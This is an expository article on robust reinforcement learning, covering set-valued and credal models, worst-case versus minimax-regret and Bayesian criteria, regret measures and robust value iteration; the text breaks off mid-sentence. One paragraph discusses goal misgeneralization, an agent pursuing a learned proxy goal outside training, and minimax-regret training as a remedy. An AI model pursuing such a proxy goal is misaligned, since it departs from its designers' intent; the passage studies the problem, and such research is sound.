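# Robust reinforcement learning in unknown environments: defining worst-case performance and what it costs to guarantee

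## What does it mean for an environment to be consistent with a model?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. The agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In *robust* reinforcement learning, the agent knows only that its environment belongs to some set of possibilities, and it needs a way of acting that earns good reward whichever one is real. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. More recently, researchers have studied whether an agent can also learn the set itself.

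### Agents, environments and policies

An *environment* specifies the distribution of the next observation and reward, given the history so far and the agent's action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be randomized and may depend on the whole history. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history, and therefore the expected cumulative reward.

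Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to an office through either the service corridor or the lobby. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, while a failed one earns nothing and leaves the robot at the depot. Assume for now that every attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 through the corridor and 0.6 through the lobby. This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), an environment whose next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. We write S and A for the numbers of states and actions.

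Theorists add up reward in two ways. In the episodic setting, each trip has a fixed number of steps, H, and the agent makes T trips. With H = 2, a robot that always tries the corridor expects 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 per trip. In the discounted setting, there is no last step, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1−γ), so this number is called the effective horizon. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A problem with only one state and a single choice per round is called a *bandit*, and its actions are called "arms".

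### Models that leave something open

The figure of 0.6 for the lobby was a simplification, because lobbies have people in them. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use a robot among people as their first example. Fixed probability distributions describe the robot's own movements and the inanimate objects fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people, whose behavior may depend on earlier encounters with the robot in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose each trip allows one attempt, and the designer is willing to assert only that a lobby attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9.

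Appel and Kosoy turn this into a definition. A *set-valued model* M assigns to each action a a set M(a) of probability distributions over observations, and the reward is a known function of the action and the observation. An environment θ is *consistent* with M, written θ ⊨ M, if

θ(h)(a) ∈ M(a) for every history h and every action a.

In the example, M(corridor) contains only the distribution with success probability 0.7, and M(lobby) contains every distribution with success probability from 0.5 to 0.9. An environment where the lobby's success probability is always 0.8 is consistent with M. So is one where the probability is 0.9 in the morning and 0.5 in the afternoon, or one where it stays at 0.9 until the robot bumps into someone and then drops permanently to 0.5. Nature (the customary name for whatever picks the distributions) can pick a different one each time, and its choice can depend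 on what the agent has done. But an environment that sets the lobby's probability to 0.45 after just one possible history is inconsistent with M, even if that history never occurs.

Whether an environment is consistent with M therefore depends on its rule, not on the record of what happened. If each attempt in the lobby succeeds half the time, ten failures in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand. They would cast doubt on M but not contradict it.

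Several models can be true of one environment. A vaguer model M′ that puts the corridor between 0.6 and 0.8 and the lobby between 0.3 and 1 is true whenever M is. Two true models need not be nested, since one may specify the corridor precisely and allow anything in the lobby, while another does the reverse. The model that allows every distribution for every action is true of every environment, but useless. True models differ in how much reward they guarantee. Under M the corridor guarantees an expected reward of 0.7 and the lobby 0.5, so the best guarantee, the *maximin value*, is 0.7. Under M′ it is 0.6. Regret is, roughly, an agent's shortfall from a benchmark. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret against every model in its class earns, on average, at least about the highest maximin value among the true models.

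The worst case ranges over every environment consistent with the model, after the agent has committed to a policy. It therefore includes environments designed by someone who has read the agent's program but cannot predict its random choices. The definition does not assume that such an opponent exists. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the opponent as only a mathematical representation of aversion to the unquantifiable part of the uncertainty.

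### Credal sets

The sets M(a) are usually *credal sets*, which are nonempty, closed and convex sets of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Kosoy uses this restriction because it loses no generality. Expected reward is linear in the distribution, so adding all the mixtures and limit points to a set doesn't change the lowest expected reward of any action.

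Kosoy illustrates the idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People usually value a bet of $100 on red from the second urn below the same bet on the first, and likewise for black. No single probability of red explains this, because the red and black bets on one urn must together be worth $100 to a bettor who cares only about expected money. But if the probability of red in the second urn can lie anywhere from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t, and each bet is valued by its worst case, then red and black are each worth 100(1/2 − t) dollars, less than the $50 they are worth on the first urn.

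The paradox describes how people behave, which does not by itself show that an artificial agent should behave the same way. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical argument. Several models may be plausible with no defensible way to assign them probabilities, and a policy that does well on average under an arbitrary prior may do very badly in one of the models.

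### Lists, balls and partial constraints

The simplest set of environments is a finite list of candidate MDPs. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studied the problem of finding one controller with guaranteed performance in every environment on the list. In the version of Brice and colleagues, which also allows states the agent cannot fully observe, one environment is chosen before the start and stays fixed. The agent can identify it by elimination, but has to act sensibly before it knows which one it is.

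Suppose one of the robot's two routes is locked all day and the other is clear. Always choosing the same route guarantees nothing, but choosing by coin toss guarantees success with probability 0.5. Brice and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that such problems may require randomness, and they prove that a mixture of at most n deterministic policies is enough for n environments. If the robot has two attempts, it can do better because it learns from a failure which route is locked.

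A set-valued model that treats the routes one at a time loses this information. Each route may succeed or fail, so by convexity each set contains every success probability from 0 to 1. An environment where both routes fail is therefore consistent with the model, and the guarantee from the coin toss falls to zero. Kosoy notes that each lottery over actions can be counted as an action in its own right, which here restores the 0.5. Appel and Kosoy treat multi-step problems similarly, with a whole episode as a single round in which the "action" is the policy for the episode and the "observation" is everything that happens in it.

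A second kind of set is a ball around a *nominal environment*, which is often a simulator. The motive is the gap between simulation and reality: a policy trained in one may fail badly in the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, and Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, both study sets of this kind. For each state and action, the set contains every next-state distribution within distance σ of the nominal one. A common choice of distance is total variation,

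D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|, summed over all states s,

which for two outcomes is simply the difference in the probability of success. A lobby with a nominal success probability of 0.7 and a radius σ of 0.2 gives back the interval from 0.5 to 0.9. But the same radius would also loosen the corridor, about which the designer has no doubts. Another feature matters a good deal later on. Lu and colleagues let the ball include outcomes that have zero probability in the nominal environment. If the simulated robot never falls down the stairs, a ball of radius 0.05 still contains environments where it does so one time in twenty. Both papers let nature's choice at one state and action be independent of its choice at another (the set is then *rectangular*), which makes computation much easier.

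The third kind consists of all the environments that obey some partial constraint, with no environment at the centre. In Kosoy's toy city, two roads lead from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. An algorithm sets the traffic lights each day. The expected traffic on the crossing road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and cinema are unknown constants. The model does not constrain the split between beach and cinema, which can depend on the weather, the films on show or the light settings. In a medical example, a patient has three symptoms. Formulas whose unknown constants are specific to the patient give the probability of the first symptom, and of the third given the other two, under each combination of drug doses. The second symptom may depend in any way on the patient's history.

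The agent in these examples doesn't know the constants or how the choice within the set is made. The constants do not change, so the agent can hope to learn them, or at least as much about them as it needs. The choice within the set may change daily, and there may be nothing to learn about it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) models both kinds of ignorance. At the start, an adversary secretly picks a true hypothesis h\* from a known class H. In each round, the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks a distribution from the credal set h\*(x), and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects the reward. Each hypothesis only partially specifies the environment, and the learner has to compete with someone who knows h\* but not the adversary's choices.

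### Realizability and the grain of truth

Most guarantees in learning theory assume *realizability*, meaning that the learner's class of models contains an exact description of the true environment. This is reasonable for a board game, but Appel and Kosoy consider it often unrealistic for the physical world, because an exact Markov description would need an astronomical number of states and the world is computationally far more complex than any agent inside it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, add that the world contains the agent itself, along with other systems that are as complex as the agent and may be modelling it. A Bayesian agent whose class doesn't contain the true environment still updates, and can become confident in a wrong answer.

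Set-valued models weaken the assumption because a true model no longer has to describe everything, but the class must still contain one. A vague model can easily be true, but it guarantees little. A model precise enough to give useful guarantees might need nearly as much detail as an exact one. The traffic and medical examples are encouraging because the decision in each depends mostly on a few stable quantities. Whether this is true of rich environments in general is an empirical question.

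The best-known alternative is *agnostic* learning, in which the learner must do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class, without any assumptions about the environment. Kosoy and Pathak observe that this usually takes an infeasible amount of data in reinforcement learning.

Realizability is harder to satisfy when agents model one another. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play a known game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may itself lie outside H, and if Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. The *grain of truth problem*, which goes back to Kalai and Lehrer, is to find a reasonably large class that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

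Small classes with this property exist. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) recount an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some round t (which may never come) or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent follows, some strategy in the class is a best reply. However, this class works only for one known game.

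Their general solution uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers queries about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the device. Such queries normally lead to contradiction, because a program could query which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in exactly these cases, so that the program produces each output half the time. Using this oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that contains all computable strategies and also the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. They also show that some strategies come arbitrarily close to best responses, with probability tending to 1, in any computable multiplayer game, even if the players do not know the game.

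A year later, Kosoy and Pathak cite progress with reflective oracles but still call the problem open. The disagreement seems to be about what counts as a solution. The strategies of Wyeth and colleagues are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists a related limitation, that agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power. So the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it has an answer, but there is still no known class of learners that could run in practice and contains its own best responses.

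Set-valued models avoid this circularity because Alice's class only needs to contain some constraint that Bob obeys, not his exact strategy. She can always include the model "Bob may do anything", but it can give a weak guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice's best worst-case policy under that model is to defect in every round, which guarantees her no more than the payoff of mutual defection.

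### Where the data come from

Results about robust learning are hard to compare without knowing what the learner has access to. With *simulator access*, which the literature calls a generative model, the learner chooses any state and action and receives a random next state from the nominal environment. Shi and colleagues work in this setting. The learner doesn't need to explore, because it can sample from any state without first reaching it.

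In Lu and colleagues' setting, the learner also trains in the nominal environment, but it has to start each episode at the beginning and reach other states by its own actions. A state that is rarely or never reached in the training environment may be common after deployment, and the learner then has little or no data about it. In both settings, the training data come from one fixed MDP, and the adversary acts only when the finished policy is evaluated.

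In the third situation, the learner has no simulator or practice period and must learn inside the environment that may act against it. The robot in the lobby learns from real people while making real deliveries, which can fail. Appel and Kosoy work in this setting, as do Kosoy and Pathak. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, study a similar setting, a two-player game where the opponent may follow a different, unknown policy in every episode and the learner never sees the opponent's actions. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses a hybrid setting, where the learner can sample both from the nominal environment and from an approximate worst case inside the uncertainty set.

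### How to read the bounds

*Sample complexity* is the number of observations a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best by the chosen measure. Shi and colleagues count single draws from a simulator, whereas Lu and colleagues count episodes of H steps each.

Theorists state such quantities up to constant factors. O(g) means at most some constant times g, Ω(g) means at least some constant times g, and Θ(g) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(g), means that logarithmic factors are also omitted. An upper bound usually holds for one algorithm on every problem in a class. A lower bound holds for every algorithm on at least one problem in the class, which may differ between algorithms. When the two bounds match, no algorithm can improve the worst-case rate over the class, though some may do better on easier problems.

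Shi and colleagues report that the sample complexity for an ordinary MDP with simulator access is Õ(SA/((1−γ)³ε²)). Doubling the number of states doubles the bound, and halving ε quadruples it. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the effective horizon ten times longer and the bound a thousand times larger. Regret bounds instead grow with the number of rounds T. If regret is of order √T, the average loss per round is of order 1/√T. Ignoring constants, that average falls to 0.01 after ten thousand rounds. With regret of order T^(2/3), reaching the same average takes a million rounds.

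The constants can be large. For ordinary bandits with A arms, T rounds and rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy quotes an upper bound of 8√(AT ln T) + 3A on the regret of a standard algorithm, and a lower bound of √(AT)/10 for any algorithm. With two arms and ten thousand rounds, the bounds are about 3,440 and 14.

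## How is performance across a set of environments measured?

Usually no single policy is best in every environment in a set. To choose between policies, a designer needs a rule that combines a policy's rewards, one from each environment, into a single score. Researchers use several such rules, and the best policy under one can do badly under another.

A two-armed bandit from Aryal and colleagues is simple enough to score by all of these measures. In each round, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability p₁ between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with a probability p₂ between 0.4 and 0.8. Otherwise the reward is 0. The agent knows these ranges but not how the probabilities are set within them. The probabilities may change every round, and an opponent may be choosing them.

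Let Θ be the set of environments and V(π, θ) the expected reward of policy π in environment θ. For now, we consider only a single round. If the agent plays arm 1 with probability q, then V(π, θ) = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂.

### The worst case

The *worst-case value* of a policy and the maximin value of the set are

W(π) = min V(π, θ) over all θ in Θ,

W\* = max W(π) over all policies π.

In the bandit, the worst environment for every q is p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.4, so W(π) = 0.4 − 0.1q. This is highest at q = 0, so a maximin agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.4. The score is the reward itself, so there is no benchmark.

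Only the lower limits matter in this calculation. The agent would still play arm 2 if arm 1's upper limit rose from 0.7 to 1, but it would switch to arm 1 if that arm's lower limit rose from 0.3 to 0.41. The decision can therefore depend entirely on a lower limit that the designer has more or less guessed.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove a general result of this kind for planners who choose, for example, the capacities of power lines. If a plan consists of n continuous quantities, then under mild conditions at most n + 1 of the scenarios are enough to determine the minimax choice, however many there are in total. In their view, minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. As a compromise, they suggest restricting the probabilities, for instance by requiring every extreme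 scenario to be less likely than the core scenario it belongs to, and taking the worst case over the remaining distributions, which form a credal set (see the previous section).

A related problem arises when one scenario is bad under every plan. Suppose a disaster causes a loss of 100 under one plan and 99 under another, while the first plan loses much less in every other scenario. The worst-case rule, maximin, chooses the second plan because its largest loss is smaller by 1. Puppe and Schlag (2006) call this focus on the worst state, however low its payoffs, a central objection to maximin. They return to the axioms of the mathematician John Milnor, who compared several decision criteria in *Games Against Nature* (1951). These axioms still single out maximin if the ranges of payoffs in different states overlap. But if payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, ignoring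 those bad states is also compatible with the axioms.

### Regret

Anderson and Zachary trace a different rule, minimax regret, to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. The regret of a policy in an environment is its shortfall from the best policy for that environment:

R(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) over all policies π′ − V(π, θ).

The rule selects the policy whose largest regret over Θ is smallest. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the reward of someone who knows θ, so it includes losses from what the agent didn't know, but not losses that no policy could have avoided. In the disaster above, the first plan has a regret of only 1.

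In the bandit, arm 1 has its largest regret when p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.8, where playing it with probability q gives an expected regret of 0.5q. Arm 2 has its largest regret when p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.4, where playing it with probability 1 − q gives 0.3(1 − q). The worst expected regret is the larger of these two values. It is minimized when they are equal, at q = 0.375, where it is 0.1875. Always playing arm 2 has a worst regret of 0.3, and always playing arm 1 has 0.5. The mixture guarantees a slightly lower expected reward than always playing arm 2, 0.3625 instead of 0.4.

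Aryal and colleagues choose arm 2 by the maximin rule, then compare agents by their worst-case regret. Their agent has lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian agent that is certain arm 1 is better, but an agent that plays arm 1 three times in eight would have had lower worst-case regret than both. An agent designed for one criterion is therefore not necessarily the best by the other.

Anderson and Zachary also compare the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimax regret does modestly better on these very simple problems, with an average cost of 0.329 compared with 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

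Regret has also become a training objective. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent learns a proxy goal that, in training, rewards much the same behavior as the designer's goal, and then pursues the proxy elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that this can happen when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. Intuitively, if the two goals conflict in only 1% of training environments, complete failure there barely lowers the average but counts in full toward the largest regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training on randomized environments, though they did not always find the minimax-regret policy.

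The weakness of minimax regret is that its benchmark depends on which options are available. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner can carry out any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z. With all three available, the rule selects Y alone. If Z is removed, it selects X and Y, even though it had not selected Z before. This happens because Y and Z together would be very cheap in one scenario. In that scenario, choosing X and Y has a regret of 3 when the combination of Y and Z is available and 1 when it is not. A firm could exploit this by proposing a project just to change which of the others are selected. The worst-case rule avoids this problem because W(π) does not depend on what else is available, a contrast that *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) also draws.

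Combining the regrets in some other way cannot fix this. Anderson and Zachary prove that when there are at least three options, any continuous rule based on regrets that never lets a third option reverse the order of two others amounts to minimizing expected cost under some fixed probabilities.

### Averaging under a prior

A Bayesian designer assigns a probability β(θ) to each environment and maximizes

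Σ β(θ)·V(π, θ), summed over all θ in Θ.

Averaging regret instead of reward leads to the same choice, since the average of the benchmark is the same for every policy. In the bandit, only the averages of p₁ and p₂ matter. A uniform prior over the allowed range gives averages of 0.5 and 0.6, which favors arm 2, as maximin does. A prior concentrated near p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.4 favors arm 1. Aryal and colleagues use such concentrated priors for the Bayesian agents in their comparison, and acknowledge that a uniform prior would have produced the same action as their own method. They argue that the limits alone do not determine a Bayesian's choice.

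*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) describes a standard argument that treats the problem as a game in which nature picks the prior. If the game has an equilibrium, the minimax policy is also optimal for a Bayesian who holds nature's prior, called the *least favorable prior*. For maximin in the bandit, one least favorable prior puts all its probability on (p₁, p₂) = (0.3, 0.4). For minimax regret, it puts probability 5/8 on (0.7, 0.4) and 3/8 on (0.3, 0.8). Both arms then have an average of 0.55, so every policy has an expected regret of 0.1875.

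A least favorable prior need not match anyone's beliefs. Lim and Park stress that it depends on the criterion and the available policies, whereas a Bayesian's prior is supposed to describe their beliefs about the world. If the agent cannot randomize, there may be no such prior. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options where the minimax choice is not optimal under any probabilities.

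### Should an agent average or prepare for the worst?

The Bayesian case rests partly on axioms. In 1954 Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions must act as if maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. One condition is the sure-thing principle. Roughly, if you would prefer option f to option g after learning that an event will happen, and also after learning that it won't, you should prefer f now. Savage had originally hoped to justify the minimax rules on the same foundations, but by the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) he counted them among the "ill-founded" devices of rival schools.

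Abraham Wald, whose work underlies statistical decision theory, defended the minimax rule in 1950 as generally reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, supplied axioms for this position. Most are conventional. The chooser can compare any two options, the comparisons are transitive and continuous, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The main change is to the usual independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a lottery between f and any third option h to the same lottery between g and h.

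An Ellsberg urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Suppose a bettor values the bets on red and on black equally. The standard independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin to choose the color is worth the same. But the coin toss wins with probability 1/2 whatever is in the urn, while either bet alone might have a much lower chance, so a cautious bettor has a reason to prefer the coin toss. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h, the option mixed into both sides of the comparison, has the same value in every state and so can't serve as a hedge. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

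They prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a credal set C such that the chooser ranks each option f by

min E_P[u(f)] over all P in C.

The preferences determine C uniquely unless the chooser is indifferent between all options. The axioms lead to Wald's rule for rewards, not to minimax regret.

This result shows that worst-case choice can be coherent, but not that a robot's designer should use it. A Bayesian also satisfies all of these axioms, with a set C that contains only one distribution. Nor do the axioms require C to contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. In robust reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the set and needs a separate justification for its boundaries.

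Another argument for averaging is that a Bayesian's plan remains optimal, under the Bayesian's own updated beliefs, after each observation. Lim and Park note that worst-case rules over several priors do not generally have this property. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You win if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, you are told so and must guess whether it is red or black. Planning to guess black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, since you win on black and on yellow, while planning to guess red guarantees only 1/3. But once you hear that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and that of red anything from 1/3 to 1. Guessing red now has the better worst case, so you want to abandon your plan to guess black.

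One remedy is to commit to the whole policy at the start, which is how the formula for W(π) already works. Another is to change how the agent updates. The rule that Aryal and colleagues implement carries forward the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out, here the win on yellow, so the agent still guesses black. Lim and Park point to a further difficulty. If the agent starts with every possible prior and updates each one separately, it learns nothing from observations that are possible in every state, because it still has every possible posterior.

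The main practical worry about averaging is that the prior may give high probability to the wrong environments. In a bandit experiment by Aryal and colleagues, Bayesian agents that gave a common trap a probability of 1% kept choosing the trapped arm. The opposite worry about maximin is that it ignores even good data on how often different environments occur, which averaging would use. The case for maximin is strongest when nobody can defend a particular prior and the guaranteed reward is worth having.

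### Scoring an agent while it learns

A learning agent changes its policy over time, so its score has to cover many rounds. Let π_t be its policy in round t, which may be a whole episode, and θ_t the environment in that round. Comparing the agent with the best policy for each θ_t can set an unattainable standard. If (p₁, p₂) is drawn independently in every round from the least favorable prior for regret, every agent falls short of that standard by 0.1875 per round on average, because past rounds provide no information about the next draw.

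*Hindsight regret* uses a weaker benchmark, the best single policy for the environments that actually occurred:

max Σ V(π, θ_t) over all fixed policies π − Σ V(π_t, θ_t), where both sums run over t = 1, …, T.

Hindsight regret is the reward the agent loses compared with the best single policy, chosen with advance knowledge of every θ_t and used throughout. In the example just given, both arms average about 0.55 over time, so every agent has close to zero hindsight regret.

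This comparison keeps the environments as they were, even though other actions might have led to different ones. Suppose Bob cooperates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma until Alice defects, and then defects forever. If Alice always defects, her hindsight regret is zero, because defection was the best reply to each move Bob made. This measure leaves out the lasting cooperation she could have had by cooperating herself.

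*Maximin regret* asks for less. If M is the true set-valued model and W\*(M) its maximin value per round, it is

T·W\*(M) − E[r₁ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the reward the agent receives in round t. Since the competitor in Kosoy and Pathak's setting knows only M, the agent pays for having to learn M, but not for failing to predict what nature does within the limits of M. If M allows only one distribution for each action, nature has no choice to make, and maximin regret is the ordinary regret of a stochastic bandit. Appel and Kosoy then take the largest value of this quantity over all environments consistent with M.

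Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, show that low hindsight regret implies low maximin regret. The best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least as much as the maximin policy would have earned in the same rounds, and the maximin policy earns at least its guarantee. They use the weaker benchmark, maximin regret, because low hindsight regret can require a number of episodes exponential in H. Appel and Kosoy give the same reason.

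*Robust-value regret*, which Lu and colleagues use, adds up the shortcomings of the policies themselves:

Σ (W\* − W(π_t)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

This measure compares the agent with a competitor that knows the uncertainty set and always plays the policy with the best worst-case performance. In each episode, regret grows by the difference between that policy's worst-case performance and that of the agent's own policy. The formula does not include the rewards the agent actually collects.

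To see how far these measures can differ, suppose the bandit's success probabilities are (0.7, 0.4) for 900 rounds and then (0.3, 0.4) for 100. The third agent in the table plays arm 1 until it notices the change, which takes 20 rounds. All figures are expected values.

| Agent | Reward | Hindsight regret | Maximin regret | Robust-value regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 660 | 0 | −260 | 100 |
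| Always arm 2 | 400 | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm 1 for 920 rounds, then arm 2 | 668 | −8 | −268 | 92 |

Under robust-value regret, the agent that collected the least reward is the best of the three. This would be an odd way to judge agents already deployed, but it suits Lu and colleagues' learner, which is still in training and is meant to produce a good policy. Rewards collected in training have no value in themselves, and a policy that exploits a favorable simulator may fail outside it. If robust-value regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap W\* − W(π_t) tends to zero, and a policy picked at random from those played has an expected gap equal to the regret divided by T. A regret bound therefore gives a bound on sample complexity.

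In Appel and Kosoy's setting, rewards count from the start, so an agent that exploits a period of high rewards and switches policy in time loses nothing. Robust-value regret would add 0.1 for each of the 920 rounds in which the third agent played arm 1, because the arm could have yielded only 0.3. Maximin regret rises only in the 20 rounds when the arm did yield 0.3. If an agent plays the same policy π in every round, both measures equal T times W\* − W(π) in the worst case.

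### Why a worst-case benchmark can reward optimism

Maximin regret seems to require very little of an agent in a friendly environment. In the bandit, always playing arm 2 gives zero regret or less, even if arm 1 gives a reward of 0.7 forever. Aryal and colleagues' agent does this, and they defend it by arguing that an adversary might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent chooses it.

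But that agent has only one model, whereas Appel and Kosoy require low regret against every model in a class. If the regret is at most B against each of them, then

E[r₁ + … + r_T] ≥ T·W\*(M) − B for every true model M in the class,

so the agent has to earn nearly as much as the most favorable true model guarantees.

Suppose the class contains the original model and a second one that adds the assumption that arm 1 always succeeds with probability at least 0.6. Their maximin values are 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. If arm 1's success probability never falls below 0.6, both models are true. An agent whose regret is at most 200 over 10,000 rounds must then average a reward of at least 0.58 per round. It can't do that by always playing arm 2 if that arm succeeds with probability 0.4, so it has to discover that arm 1 is reliable. Adding every model with fixed success probabilities would require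 the agent to average nearly 0.7 whenever arm 1's success probability stays at 0.7.

The agent does not need to know in advance that the environment is friendly, but the class has to contain a model that describes what makes it friendly and that remains true. In the table's environment, arm 1 eventually drops to 0.3. This makes the second model false, although it fits the first 900 rounds perfectly, and only the original model still implies a guarantee, an average of about 0.4.

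## How is the best worst-case policy computed when the set is known?

Once a designer has chosen a set of environments, finding the policy with the highest worst-case value is a planning problem, which requires computation but no further data.

A *robust MDP* has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but it replaces the single transition rule with an uncertainty set U of them. Nature picks one rule P from U and keeps it, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent wants a policy π that achieves

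W\* = max over π of min over P in U of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces this problem to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. In the standard version, due to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, each state-action pair has its own set U(s, a) of next-state distributions. This is the rectangular case described earlier, called *sa-rectangular* in full.

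If the designer builds U from data, U might not contain the true transition rule. Suppose it does with probability at least 95%. Then, with probability at least 95%, the robust policy's expected reward in the true environment is no lower than its computed worst-case value.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may come next:

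v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a)·[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)], summed over all s′.

The robust version follows from the same reasoning. Let v(s) be the best guarantee from state s. The agent takes action a, nature picks a distribution p from U(s, a), and the next state s′ is drawn from p. In a rectangular set, nature's choice at (s, a) places no limits on its choices elsewhere, so the best guarantee from s′ onwards is simply v(s′). Nature therefore picks the p with the lowest expected value, and the agent picks the action for which this lowest value is highest:

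v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

If the agent later returns to s and repeats the action, nature's minimization problem is the same, so the same transition probabilities still solve it. A single fixed transition rule is therefore enough to produce the worst case.

The derivation fails without rectangularity, because the worst distribution at one state may rule out the worst distribution at another. The equation would still have a solution, but it would be computed as if both could occur together.

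### Robust value iteration

*Robust value iteration* solves the equation by repeated substitution:

1. Start with any guess v₀(s) for each state, such as 0.
2. For each state s and action a, find the distribution in U(s, a) that gives the lowest expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γv_t(s′). Record this lowest value as Q(s, a).
3. Set v_{t+1}(s) to the largest Q(s, a) among the actions in s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state's value changes by more than ε(1−γ). Then choose an action with the highest Q(s, a) in each state.

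The parcel robot still succeeds with probability 0.7 through the corridor and 0.5 to 0.9 through the lobby, but now γ = 0.9 and the number of attempts is unlimited. Success is always worth more than another attempt, so nature sets the lobby's probability to 0.5. Starting from v₀ = 0, the value of the depot rises to 0.7, then 0.889, then 0.940, and approaches 0.959. With the depot at 0.959, an attempt through the lobby is worth only 0.932, so the robot uses the corridor.

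The method converges because each round of updates shrinks the errors. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the updated guesses differ by at most γd, since averaging, minimizing and maximizing cannot widen the gap. When the procedure stops, the values are within ε of the true ones, and Grand-Clément shows that the resulting policy is within 2εγ/(1−γ) of the best guarantee. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the initial values are zero and ε = 0.01, his bound on the number of rounds is 70 for γ = 0.9 and 922 for γ = 0.99.

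Ordinary value iteration converges at the same rate. The extra computation in robust planning comes from step 2, where a minimization over U(s, a) replaces a simple average. Whether robust planning is practical therefore depends largely on the shape of these sets.

### A game against nature

In these calculations, nature's aim is the opposite of the agent's, so the problem is a *zero-sum game*, in which every reward the agent gains is a loss for nature. We can split each time step into two moves. The agent chooses an action a in state s, which takes the game to an intermediate position (s, a). Nature then chooses a distribution from U(s, a), and the next state is drawn from it. Lloyd Shapley introduced games of this general type, *stochastic games*, in 1953, and Satia and Lave noticed the connection between them and this problem.

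If we fix the agent's policy, nature's problem is an ordinary MDP in which the actions are next-state distributions and the rewards are the agent's rewards with the sign reversed. Standard MDP methods can therefore find the worst case for any given policy.

In most games, moving second is an advantage. If nature announced its transition rule first, the agent could tailor its policy to it, so we might expect the agent to do better than W\*. In a rectangular set, it does not:

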